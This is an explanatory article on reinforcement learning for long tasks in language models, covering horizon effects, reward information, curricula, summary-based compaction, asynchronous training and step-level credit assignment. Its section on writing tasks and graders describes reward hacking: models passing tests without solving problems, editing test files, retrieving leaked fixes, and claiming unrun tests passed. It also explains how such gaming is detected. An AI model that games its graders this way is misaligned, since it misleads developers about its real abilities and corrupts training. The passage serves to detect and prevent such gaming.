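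The experiment isolates only one source of difficulty. The network uses the same skill at every step, receives frequent rewards and never has to explore to find its first success. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on multi-turn training, uses the result to support its premise that the number of turns allowed in training should depend on the model's competence. But the result is weak support for that premise, because the digit task has no turns and no early choice affects a later one.

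*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) objects more generally that Hilton and colleagues and other early researchers did not validate how well their fitted laws predict. In its own experiments, the average return did not extrapolate reliably, but a variant of the Elo rating used in chess did. The paper argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments.

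### A billion steps of robot data

More data may not help at all if the learning method handles long tasks badly. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. They used four difficult simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm moves several cubes; in two, it solves versions of the puzzle game Lights Out; and in the last, a humanoid robot walks through a large maze. For each task they recorded up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount.

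Four standard methods failed completely on the cube task, and none solved all four tasks. Success rates often stopped rising well below 100% as the data grew. Enlarging the network to 591 million parameters, up to 35 times the original size, helped somewhat on some tasks but was not enough to master them. The recorded behaviour was probably not the cause of these failures, because the methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts.

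The researchers suspected that bootstrapping was part of the cause, because it can pass a critic's errors back along the whole episode. They tested this on a "combination lock" with $H$ states in a fixed order. Each state has two actions, a correct one that moves the system forward and a wrong one that sends it back to the start. One version of the algorithm learned each forecast from the next step. The other learned from 64 steps ahead, so its chain of forecasts was 64 times shorter.

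As $H$ rose from 256 to 4,096, the one-step version got worse faster. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's forecasts were much further from the true values, especially far from the end. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little.

Looking several steps ahead also improved results on many of the robot tasks. On others, including the cube task, it helped to split the policy into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that pursues them. The researchers' own method, SHARSA, combines both changes and was the only one to achieve more than trivial success on all four tasks, though even it did not master all four.

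These results do not mean that language models will reach a similar plateau. Neither GRPO nor PPO with $\lambda = 1$ relies on bootstrapping, so errors do not build up in this way. A longer lock is also harder because each added state has its own correct action to learn, which is not true of the digit task. The lock has $H$ states, so even the theoretical bound of Zhang, Ji and Du grows with its length.

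### Measurements on language models

In September 2026, Fu, Frans and colleagues measured the effect of task length directly on small language models in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. They built tasks from $n$ subproblems, with up to 512 tokens for each. In one task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved $n$ independent arithmetic puzzles. In another, a 4-billion-parameter model applied $n$ operations to a matrix, each to the result of the previous one. A model received the outcome reward only if it got every subproblem right.

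With this reward, the number of rollouts needed to reach a given success rate grew exponentially with $n$, because complete successes became rarer. If the model solves each subproblem with probability $p$, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient is proportional to $p^{n/2}$. Keeping that ratio constant requires averaging over about $p^{-n}$ times as many rollouts. At $p = 0.9$, that is about 3 times as many for 10 subproblems, 194 times for 50, and 38,000 times for 100.

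At $p = 0.99$, 100 subproblems require only 2.7 times as many rollouts, so a model that first becomes reliable on short tasks may avoid most of the exponential growth in rollouts. Giving the model credit for the fraction of subproblems it solves also helps. The signal-to-noise ratio then falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of rollouts grows in proportion to $n$, as in the earlier example with independent noise at each step.

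Fu and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on synthetic maths problems that require chains of 8, 16 or 24 steps. Every run used 400 million training tokens.

| Training | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome reward only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Credit for progress in each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

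With only an outcome reward, doubling the chain from 8 to 16 steps cut the gain from 55 percentage points to less than 3. On the short problems, the outcome reward worked slightly better than rewarding progress.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and that longer tasks such as agentic coding need separate tests. No public measurement of this kind appears to exist for frontier models or for episodes of hundreds of turns. One also cannot simply extend the curve to longer tasks. Zhang, who estimated how much weaker the signal per action becomes at 100 turns, warns that no universal multiplier gives the noise from the horizon alone, because the noise also depends on the baseline, the distribution of episodes, and how strongly the gradient contributions of different actions vary together.

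### Learning on short tasks only

A developer could avoid training on long episodes if skills from short tasks carried over to long ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this kind of transfer for systems that learn to reach goals. A policy generalises over the horizon if training it to reach nearby goals also makes it better at reaching distant ones.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on four-step tasks completed all tasks of that length, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Accumulated mistakes explain only part of the decline, because even when the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, the model chose the right action beyond the fourth step only 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% in sixteen-step tasks. But the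 model learned by imitating correct examples, without reinforcement learning, and the longer tasks also contained more accumulated material to track.

In one experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a model on very hard maths problems, giving credit for intermediate results and limiting its replies to either 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. When both versions could later use 16,000 tokens, the one trained with the 4,000-token limit did better. The researchers suggest that the 8,000-token version had learned to guess early to finish within its limit. The 4,000-token version never finished during training, so all its reward came from useful intermediate results.

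### Cotra's effective horizon length

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a framework for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Hilton and colleagues explain that the framework uses the human brain to estimate how many parameters a transformative model would need, and scaling laws to estimate the computing power for training it. The amount of training data is proportional to what Cotra called the "effective horizon length", which accounts for the delay, sparsity and noise of rewards, as well as other features that make feedback less useful.

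Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. For a model of a given size, an effective horizon ten times as long therefore means ten times the compute. If the effective horizon equalled the feedback delay, moving from feedback every second to feedback after an eight-hour working day would multiply the compute by 28,800. The forecast could change by several orders of magnitude depending on whether transformative AI needs training on long tasks.

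The digit experiment partly supports this proportional rule. The amount of data needed grew linearly with the horizon, but on top of a fixed amount, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether that fixed amount ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks. They also found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as on digits with $h = 1$. Dota 2's longer horizon is a plausible reason, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

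Results from language models suggest that a task's effective horizon also depends on the training method. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, the same chain of subproblems required exponentially more rollouts with one kind of reward than with another. With an all-or-nothing reward, the effective horizon can grow much faster than the length of the task.

Pretraining may further reduce the amount of training that long tasks require. Hilton and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, and they expect models that already have useful representations to need less experience. A language model acquires much of its ability by predicting the next token, with feedback at every token. It then has to learn only the remaining ability from long episodes, so applying the long-horizon multiplier to the whole training run would overestimate the compute. Developers do not appear to have published how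 much a frontier model still has to learn this way, so outsiders cannot test Cotra's rule on the systems it was meant for.

### Information in a pass-or-fail reward

Information theory gives a limit that applies to any training method. A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If an episode succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it passed provides on average

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

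bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at $p = 0.5$. An episode of 100,000 tokens with only a pass-or-fail reward thus yields at most 0.00001 bit of reward information per token. For rare successes the figure is much lower.

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Tokens per bit, at 100,000 tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 213,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.2 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 8.8 million |

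At a fixed success rate, doubling the episode length doubles the number of tokens per bit. If the model also succeeds less often on the longer task, that number rises further.

The limit also gives a minimum number of episodes for some tasks. Learning a combination lock with 4,096 states and two equally likely answers for each requires 4,096 bits of information. If the only feedback were whether the lock opened, the system would need at least 4,096 episodes to learn every answer, and in practice vastly more, because almost every early attempt would fail. More detailed feedback raises the limit. A count of tests passed out of 240 can carry up to 7.9 bits, and a separate pass-or-fail reward for each of 240 turns can carry up to 240 bits.

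Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thought reinforcement learning used computing power inefficiently, partly because it provides so little information. In October 2025 he estimated that it provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction. In pretraining, the model gets a new correct answer to learn from at every token. If each token carried only one bit of information on average, 100,000 tokens would provide 100,000 bits, while the episode would provide at most one.

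Ord's main evidence was OpenAI's published charts of results on AIME, a mathematics competition. For the model o1, about 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from roughly 33% to 66%, while letting the model think for 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. Matching that 60-point gain through reinforcement learning would take a 10,000-fold increase at the rate shown for o1. A later chart for o3 fitted this pattern, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

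Ord then compared this with pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggested that 100 times as much pretraining, about the difference between successive GPT generations, improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much thinking. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking time for the same gain, so matching that pretraining increase would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total compute because developers started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord concluded that developers had nearly exhausted the gains they could get from reinforcement learning with little added compute.

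The extrapolation rests on few data points. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis of the o1 charts, and all these scores come from competition maths and do not directly measure the effect of episode length. A different reward, a better way to assign credit or a better starting model could change the slope.

One objection to the information argument is that bits differ greatly in value. Suppose running the tests before finishing raises a coding model's success rate from 25% to 75%. As the earlier calculation showed, about a dozen episodes can reveal this difference, and their results carry at most 12 bits. The lesson then helps with every later task. A finished 100,000-token program written by a person contains far more bits, but many of them concern names, formatting and comments, and the text may not show when the person ran the tests.

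The model's own episodes also show which of its habits fail, which human text cannot show directly. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning can find solutions beyond its training data and exceed human performance, which imitation generally does not. If a pretrained model already has 1,000 strategies for a task, identifying the best one takes only about 10 bits of information in principle, though real episodes rarely provide that information so efficiently. The objection is strongest when a few decisions matter and the model can already carry them out, and much weaker for a task like the combination lock, where every added step brings something new to learn.

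## Setting up long tasks and running long episodes

Developers need a good reason to train on long tasks, because each episode takes a lot of compute and its final reward provides little information. The usual reason is that short tasks leave some skills untrained. For example, a model that proves lemmas (small intermediate results in mathematics) from a prepared list never has to decide which lemmas are worth proving. If it instead has to prove a theorem that needs months of exploration, it can succeed only by picking useful lemmas itself, so its reward depends on that judgement.

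The objection is that training can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally. A model with poor judgement about lemmas might need a million attempts of a million tokens each, a trillion tokens in total, to prove the theorem once. *A Bear Case*, an online essay whose author expects no known method to lead to artificial general intelligence, prompted a debate on this point. Some participants expected developers to solve the problem by gradually lengthening tasks. Others replied that this would stop working once tasks reached a certain length. They argued that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, and that these don't include keeping track of many interlocking parts.

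A long task also doesn't necessarily exercise judgement. In the talk that AI Engineer wrote up, Chengxi Taylor argued that narrowly specified coding tasks have few acceptable solutions, so success on them is weak evidence that a model can search a large space of strategies. Her company built KellyBench, in which a model starts with £100,000 and develops betting strategies for a simulated year of Premier League football. Every frontier model in the evaluation she presented lost money on average, though this doesn't show that training on such tasks would have improved them.

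### Writing tasks and graders

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a problem, an environment and a way of checking the result. DeepSeek uses models to produce coding tasks in bulk. One agent (a model with tools) confirms that a software project runs in an isolated container, picks a starting point in the project's history and decides what the tests should cover. Some tests must fail at the start and pass after a correct change, while others must pass both times, to catch changes that break something else. A second agent prepares the container, writes the test code and removes any traces of the solution.

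Several other agents then attempt the task. A separate inspector reads their attempts and looks for a broken environment, tests that don't match the instructions, and ways to pass without doing the work. A repair agent fixes the faults, adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard, and sends the task back for inspection. DeepSeek says it used no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all its gains from this stage of training to better tasks and environments. This is DeepSeek's own assessment, but it suggests that much of the work now goes into building tasks and environments.

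Tests are the easiest grader to automate, but a model can pass them without solving the problem. It can write code that handles only the tested inputs, edit the test files if it has access, or find the original fix in the project's version history. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of published successes on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, came from weak tests or from solutions leaked into training data.

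Many results, such as business reports, have no test that can check them, so a grader can instead score them with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, Sungrae Park, Sanghoon Kim and colleagues (2026) evaluated models this way on Korean office work. One task required screening dozens of transactions against four money-laundering rules and delivering a written report and a spreadsheet that agreed with each other. Their model scored 99.8 for file format across the benchmark but 79.2 for quality. If a developer used such a rubric as a reward, a model could earn easy points for headings and formats without improving the analysis, so it helps to track each criterion separately.

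A second model can also judge the result, either with a rubric or by comparing several attempts. A judge that sees only the final report may reward confident writing, or believe a claim that all the tests passed when the model never ran them. Giving the judge the full record of commands makes it harder for the model to lie about the tests. Memory tools can create another loophole. Taylor pointed out that retrieving an earlier result is legitimate when the task is to build on past research, but defeats the purpose when the model is supposed to work out the answer itself.

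GRPO can make a loophole spread quickly. If one rollout in a group of 16 finds a way to cheat and the other 15 fail, each token in the cheating rollout gets an advantage of about +3.87, compared with +1.73 if four rollouts had succeeded. GRPO reinforces rarer successes more strongly, so a faulty grader does the most damage on the hardest tasks.

The clearest sign of gaming is that the training reward rises while an independent check, such as a second set of tests or a human review, shows no improvement. A sudden jump in success on a task that every earlier rollout had failed is also a reason to read the successful episodes. DeepSeek audits a task again whenever it reuses it in a new training run, because the new rollouts may reveal loopholes that the first inspectors missed.

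### Building long tasks from short ones

A curriculum starts training on easier tasks and moves on to harder ones. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds its curriculum from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by using each problem's answer as a number in the next. In one example, the first answer is the $10 a babysitter earns. In the second problem, a wallet costs ten times that amount, and the buyer needs $5 more. In the third, that 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter someone regularly sends to friends, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model receives a reward only for the final answer, so nobody has to label the intermediate steps.

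The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model in stages with a variant of GRPO, spending 200 updates on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Three comparison runs used the same amount of compute without stages. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent by chain length.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
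| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Lengthening in stages | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

If mistakes on each problem were independent, an accuracy of 82.8% on single problems would give 68.5% on chains of two, but the untrained model scored 35.1%. Carrying results forward therefore seems to be a separate skill, which would explain why more practice on single problems hardly helped with chains. The random mix is a less convincing comparison, because training on it made the model much worse at chains than no training. A fifth of the problems in the mix were single ones that the model usually solved, so a lack of successes can't be the whole explanation, and that run may have had some other fault.

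Motwani and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned anything new, the question at issue in the earlier debate. They gave the trained and untrained models chains of six to eight problems, longer than any used in training, and allowed up to 128 attempts at each. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the untrained model should have caught up over that many attempts, but it stayed clearly behind. This counts against the view that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, though the trained model solved only 2.2% of eight-problem chains in a single attempt.

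Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5% (from about one and a half to three of the 30 problems), compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on logic puzzles but fell slightly on geometry.

The paper proves that staged training can reduce the number of rollouts needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the chain. The proof assumes that each added step has its own skill and that the model almost masters one length before it moves to the next. To succeed half the time on a 100-step task, a model would need to be about 99.3% reliable at every step. In the experiment, the model was solving only 56% of two-problem chains when it moved on to chains of three. The proof therefore supports the general idea of a curriculum but doesn't explain these results.

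### Starting near the end

A developer can also shorten a task by letting the model begin with most of the work already done. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Depth Before Breadth* on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 turns, and WebShop, a simulated online shop with up to 15. The method needs one successful episode of each training task as a reference. The model first takes over near the end of that episode. Once it succeeds reliably from there, the starting point moves back a few turns, and this repeats until the model does the whole task. Each new starting point is therefore only a few turns from situations the model can already handle.

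One drawback is that the model learns to stay close to the reference. During this backward stage on WebShop, the researchers sampled eight openings at a time and counted how many different situations they led to. The average fell from 4.1 to 2.2. They therefore added a forward stage, in which the model starts from the beginning of the task and also trains on the situations it reaches. This raised the average to 6.7, and it later settled at 4.9.

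With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method reached 90.1% success on ALFWorld and 80.2% on WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. With 7 billion parameters it reached 96.1% and 82.6%, compared with 77.6% and 66.1%. The backward stage alone gave the smaller model 68.8% on WebShop, and adding the forward stage raised this to 74.7%. The rest of the gain came from scoring the opening and the continuation of each rollout separately.

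Some of the method's advantage over GRPO comes from having successful reference episodes to start from, rather than from a better order of training. The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper. The reported margins of error cover repeated evaluations of one trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

The method also needs environments that can restart in the middle of a task. To begin the 240-turn software repair at turn 200, a developer has to restore the files, installed packages, running programs and databases as they were then, along with the model's text so far. A snapshot of the container can preserve much of this. Without one, the developer could replay the first 199 turns, but only if every command has the same effect each time. Developers can't rewind a live website or a customer's inbox, so tasks that use them need simulated versions.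 DeepSeek builds mock tools that imitate the inputs, outputs and restrictions of real business software.

### Training a model to summarise its own work

Compaction lets an episode continue beyond the context window by replacing most of its history with a summary. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agent software typically asks the model to summarise its progress when the window is 90% to 95% full, then starts a fresh context with the summary. Some developers, including Cursor, now also use compaction during reinforcement learning.

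A bad summary can ruin an otherwise good episode, for example by leaving out the path of the faulty file. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by keeping the model that did the repairs fixed and changing the one that wrote the summaries. Success on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, depending on which model wrote the summaries.

They then trained a single model to do both jobs. When its window is nearly full, the model writes a summary, then continues from that summary and its last two turns. The final task reward applies to the summary tokens as well as the rest of the work. With a window of 80,000 tokens and up to three summaries, an episode can run to nearly 320,000 tokens. The table gives success rates in percent for a model with 106 billion parameters, with compaction on in every test. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

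| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries not trained | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| With compaction, summaries trained | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Training the summaries added 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used 200 of its tasks, so this is about four more successes, a difference no larger than the spread between repeated evaluations. The evidence is stronger for a smaller model on Terminal-Bench, where training the summaries raised success from 12.4% to 20.2%. The larger model's summaries grew longer and more detailed when they were trained and shorter when they were not. Ordinary training with a 160,000-token window and no compaction reached only 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so a larger window was not an adequate substitute here.

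The final reward is a weak signal for a summary, because hundreds of later actions also affect it. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct one. After each compaction, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens given the summary with those it assigns given the full history. The smaller the difference, the higher the summary's reward. The model also learns to act on the summary as it would on the full history. With a 4-billion-parameter model and a 32,000-token window, this raised scores by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 on the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, compared with the task reward alone.

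The comparison needs no extra rollouts, but the model has to process the old history and the new work together, which can take almost twice its normal context window. A summary could also score well by preserving a mistaken plan, so the researchers keep the task reward alongside the new one.

Summaries can also make training unstable. *FoldAct* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which poor summaries leave out important information, the model earns less reward, and the resulting updates make both its actions and its summaries worse. One of the paper's remedies, similar to *RECAP*'s, penalises differences between how the model behaves with the summary and with the full history.

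### What waiting costs

In the simplest set-up, a batch of rollouts starts together and the model is updated when the last one finishes. If the slowest rollout in each batch takes 10 hours, 1,000 updates take 10,000 hours, or 417 days, even if the updates take no time. If the slowest rollout takes a week, only 52 updates fit in a year.

*DORA* (2026) explains that extra computing power does little to speed up the slowest rollouts, because memory access limits how fast a model can generate text. Dropping these rollouts would lose rich learning signals, so most of the hardware sits idle until they finish. If 128 rollouts run in parallel and take 2 hours on average but the longest takes 10, the machines are idle 80% of the time.

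Asynchronous training avoids this by starting a new rollout as soon as one ends and updating the model whenever enough have finished. In the same example, 64 rollouts finish each hour, so the developer can update the model with 128 rollouts every 2 hours, and 1,000 updates take 83 days instead of 417. The drawback is policy lag, the gap between the model version that generated a rollout and the version being updated with it. In this example, the model is updated five times during a 10-hour episode.

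Adding hardware increases the lag. With ten times as many machines, an update could happen every 12 minutes and the whole run would take just over 8 days, but the 10-hour episode would span 50 updates. Taylor reported that, in her company's experience, a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. Under that limit, 10-hour episodes allow one update every 75 minutes, so 1,000 updates take at least 52 days. Week-long episodes allow just over 400 updates a year instead of 52. Additional machines could then only make each batch larger, which reduces noise but doesn't give the model more opportunities to build on what it has learned.

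A developer can also update the model before an episode ends by using a critic's forecast in place of the reward. This removes the wait, but the critic's errors then affect the training. *APRIL* (2025) instead pauses unfinished rollouts and resumes them after the update, so different versions of the model generate different parts of the same episode.

### Learning from an older model's actions

The policy gradient assumes that the current model generated the rollouts. If an older version did, a correction can multiply each token's weight in the update by the ratio

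$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 15%. The current model would choose it 1.5 times as often, so the token counts 1.5 times as much.

An exact correction for a whole episode multiplies the ratios of all its tokens, which is impractical for long episodes. If each of 180,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.001, the product would be about $10^{78}$. Developers therefore usually correct each token separately. This keeps the weights manageable but leaves some bias, because it does not account for the possibility that the current model might never have reached the same situation.

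Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compute the ratio for each token and leave the token out of the update if its ratio is too high or too low. In their coding experiments, they kept tokens with ratios between 0.2 and 4. The rest of the episode is still used, so a long rollout isn't discarded because a few of its tokens are out of date.

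They also replaced GRPO's groups with a single rollout per task. A group can't enter training until its slowest rollout has finished. If 10% of rollouts are slow, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one slow rollout, and the finished rollouts in those groups go out of date in the meantime. Without a group to provide the average, the method needs a critic, which the researchers update twice for every update of the model.

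In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates. GRPO with the new token filter remained stable and reached 70.8% on the maths benchmark BeyondAIME, compared with 54.8% for ordinary GRPO before its collapse. Switching to single rollouts raised this to 74.8%, so most of the gain came from the filter. On SWE-bench Verified, single rollouts reached 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the filter and 23.0% before training. The developers of the open GLM-5.2 model used both this method and *CompactionRL*.

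The critic can be out of date too. A critic trained on old rollouts learns to predict how well the old model would do, which biases the advantage estimates for the current model (*BRACE*, 2026). The paper's correction gave the best result on 13 of 16 measures across four long-horizon tasks.

Problems like these may appear late in training. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, single rollouts and filtered groups performed similarly at first and differed clearly only after about 400 updates. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) warns that a short run can't show whether a recipe works. For a developer whose episodes last a week, 400 updates could take most of a year.

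### How slow episodes drop out

Time limits can teach a model to hurry. Suppose quick attempts take 2 hours and succeed 30% of the time, while thorough ones take 10 hours and succeed 50% of the time. If a 5-hour limit counts unfinished episodes as failures, thorough attempts never earn a reward, so training makes them rarer even though they would succeed more often. If the developer discards unfinished episodes instead, the model learns only from quick ones. Asynchronous training has the same bias at the start of a run, because only quick attempts can finish in the first few hours.

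Limits on policy lag have a similar effect. With an update every 12 minutes and a maximum lag of eight updates, no episode much longer than an hour and a half could be used for training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) therefore separates the lag that builds up while a rollout is being generated from the lag that builds up in the queue. Its method counts queue time in full but reduces the penalty for slow generation if the current model would still behave much as the old one did on the text so far. This keeps rollouts of hard problems from being excluded merely because they take longer.

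Long failures can also have too much influence. If every token counts equally, a failed episode of 180,000 tokens affects the update as much as 18 failures of 10,000 tokens, which may teach the model to stop early. *FlashREINFORCE* limits this by normalising the contribution of each rollout. Li and colleagues, however, got better results by counting tokens equally. When they instead averaged within each stretch between summaries, episodes with many summaries gained extra influence, and success on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 60.0%. The two papers used different training methods and tasks, so the best weighting may depend on the set-up.

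| Failure | Symptoms | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| No successes | Rewards stay at zero and almost all groups fail completely | Whether the environment works and the task is solvable; shorter versions or later starting points |
| Collapse into short answers | Episodes get shorter while success on long tasks stalls or falls | Time limits, rules for discarding old rollouts, and the weight of long failures |
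| Gamed graders | Reward rises but independent checks show no gain; a previously unsolved task suddenly becomes easy | Successful episodes, access to test files, leaked solutions and easy rubric points |
| Unstable updates | Reward collapses after a period of progress; token ratios drift far from 1 | Policy lag, the critic's accuracy and the quality of summaries |

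## Methods for dividing credit among the steps

GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same weight and relies on many rollouts to show which steps helped. Long rollouts take a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. Zhang counts 56 such methods for language models between January 2024 and July 2026. Many of them keep GRPO's comparison of whole rollouts and add a more local signal. That signal can come from other rollouts, from the known result, from visible progress in the environment or from a trained model's predictions.

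### Comparing rollouts at the same state

GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), which Feng and colleagues published in 2025, compares single steps as well as whole rollouts. The algorithm finds situations that several rollouts had in common, such as the same page of an online shop, and compares what followed. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on GiGPO, gives the step-level advantage as

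$$A_t^{S} = \frac{\hat{g}_t - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\hat{g}_t$ is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of this sum over all steps taken from the same observed situation. GiGPO adds it to the episode-level advantage $A^E$, which works as in GRPO:

$$A_t = A^E + \omega A_t^{S}.$$

The number $\omega$ is the same for every step.

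Suppose a model in a simulated kitchen has five steps to heat an egg and put it on the table. Rollouts 1 and 2 complete the task without unnecessary steps. Rollout 3 washes the egg first, so it reaches the table with no steps left to put the egg down. Rollout 4 takes a tomato instead of the egg. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO assigns an advantage of +1 to every step of the first two rollouts and −1 to every step of the others.

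All four rollouts are in the same situation at steps 1 and 2, so the same-state comparison gives the same numbers as GRPO there. At step 3, rollouts 1, 2 and 3 all hold the cold egg. Their results are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so heating the egg gets +0.71 and washing it gets −1.41. From step 4 on, rollouts 1 and 2 share situations but both succeed, so their steps get 0. Steps taken in a situation that no other rollout reaches also get 0 in this example.

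| Step | Rollouts 1 and 2 (succeed) | Rollout 3 (fails) | Rollout 4 (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the fridge: +1 | Opens the fridge: −1 | Opens the fridge: −1 |
| 2 | Take the egg: +1 | Takes the egg: −1 | Takes a tomato: −1 |
| 3 | Heat the egg: +0.71 | Washes the egg: −1.41 | Heats the tomato: 0 |
| 4 | Walk to the table: 0 | Heats the egg: 0 | Walks to the table: 0 |
| 5 | Put the egg down: 0 | Walks to the table: 0 | Puts the tomato down: 0 |
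| *GRPO, every step* | *+1* | *−1* | *−1* |

Washing the egg now has a larger negative weight than under GRPO, and the sensible steps after it have none. With $\omega = 1$, GiGPO's sum of the two advantages is −2.41 for washing the egg and −1 for heating it one step later.

Rollout 3 correctly takes the egg but gets a negative weight for that step. Across the group, the weights still favor the egg overall, since taking it gets +1 twice and −1 once, while taking the tomato gets −1. But with a single pass-or-fail reward, this comparison can never give a positive weight to a good step in a failed rollout, because a result of 0 is never above average.

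The method also works only if situations recur. Even an exact match can mislead, because two rollouts may be on the same shop page when one has twelve steps left and the other has two. HGPO, a later method, therefore accounts for the preceding steps when forming groups.

Matches are probably rarer in web research, where differently worded searches return different results. Yin and colleagues tested GiGPO there as a baseline for their own method. On BrowseComp-Plus, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 38.2% with GiGPO and 33.3% with GRPO, while an 8-billion-parameter model scored 26.1% with GiGPO and 27.7% with GRPO. The smaller model trained with GiGPO did not open a document containing the answer for any of the test questions. On GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and tools, a third model scored 23.4% before training, 34.3% after GRPO and 13.3% after GiGPO. Yin and colleagues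 had little reason to tune a rival method well, but their results suggest that gains in a simulated kitchen may not carry over to web research.

### Judging steps once the result is known

Another approach asks which actions look more likely in hindsight. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, start from the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

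One method multiplies a step's usual credit by a ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability that the model takes the action in that situation given that the episode succeeds, and the denominator is the same probability across all episodes. If a coding model opens a certain file in 30% of successful rollouts but in 10% of all rollouts, the ratio is 3, and the step gets three times the usual credit. A ratio below 1 reduces the credit.

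HCAPO, the method from Tan and colleagues, estimates the ratio's numerator without new rollouts. It adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and computes the probability the model now assigns to the words it wrote earlier. For the denominator, HCAPO uses the average of these hindsight scores over the whole episode, because Tan and colleagues consider the true probability too hard to compute. It then limits the ratio to a fixed range, multiplies it by the discounted final reward and adds a standardised version of the result to GRPO's advantage.

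The substitute denominator changes what the ratio measures. If opening the fridge has a probability of 0.9 whether or not the model knows the outcome, the exact ratio is 1. But if the average hindsight score in the episode is 0.6, HCAPO's ratio is 1.5. A routine step can therefore get more credit than a surprising step that decided the result.

Another limit is that the method cannot locate the mistake in a failed episode. The final reward is 0, so every step has a hindsight value of 0 whatever its ratio. Zhang also points out that knowing the result does not show whether a step contributed to it or the agent was lucky. Testing whether a step mattered would require restoring the environment to the moment before it and trying something else.

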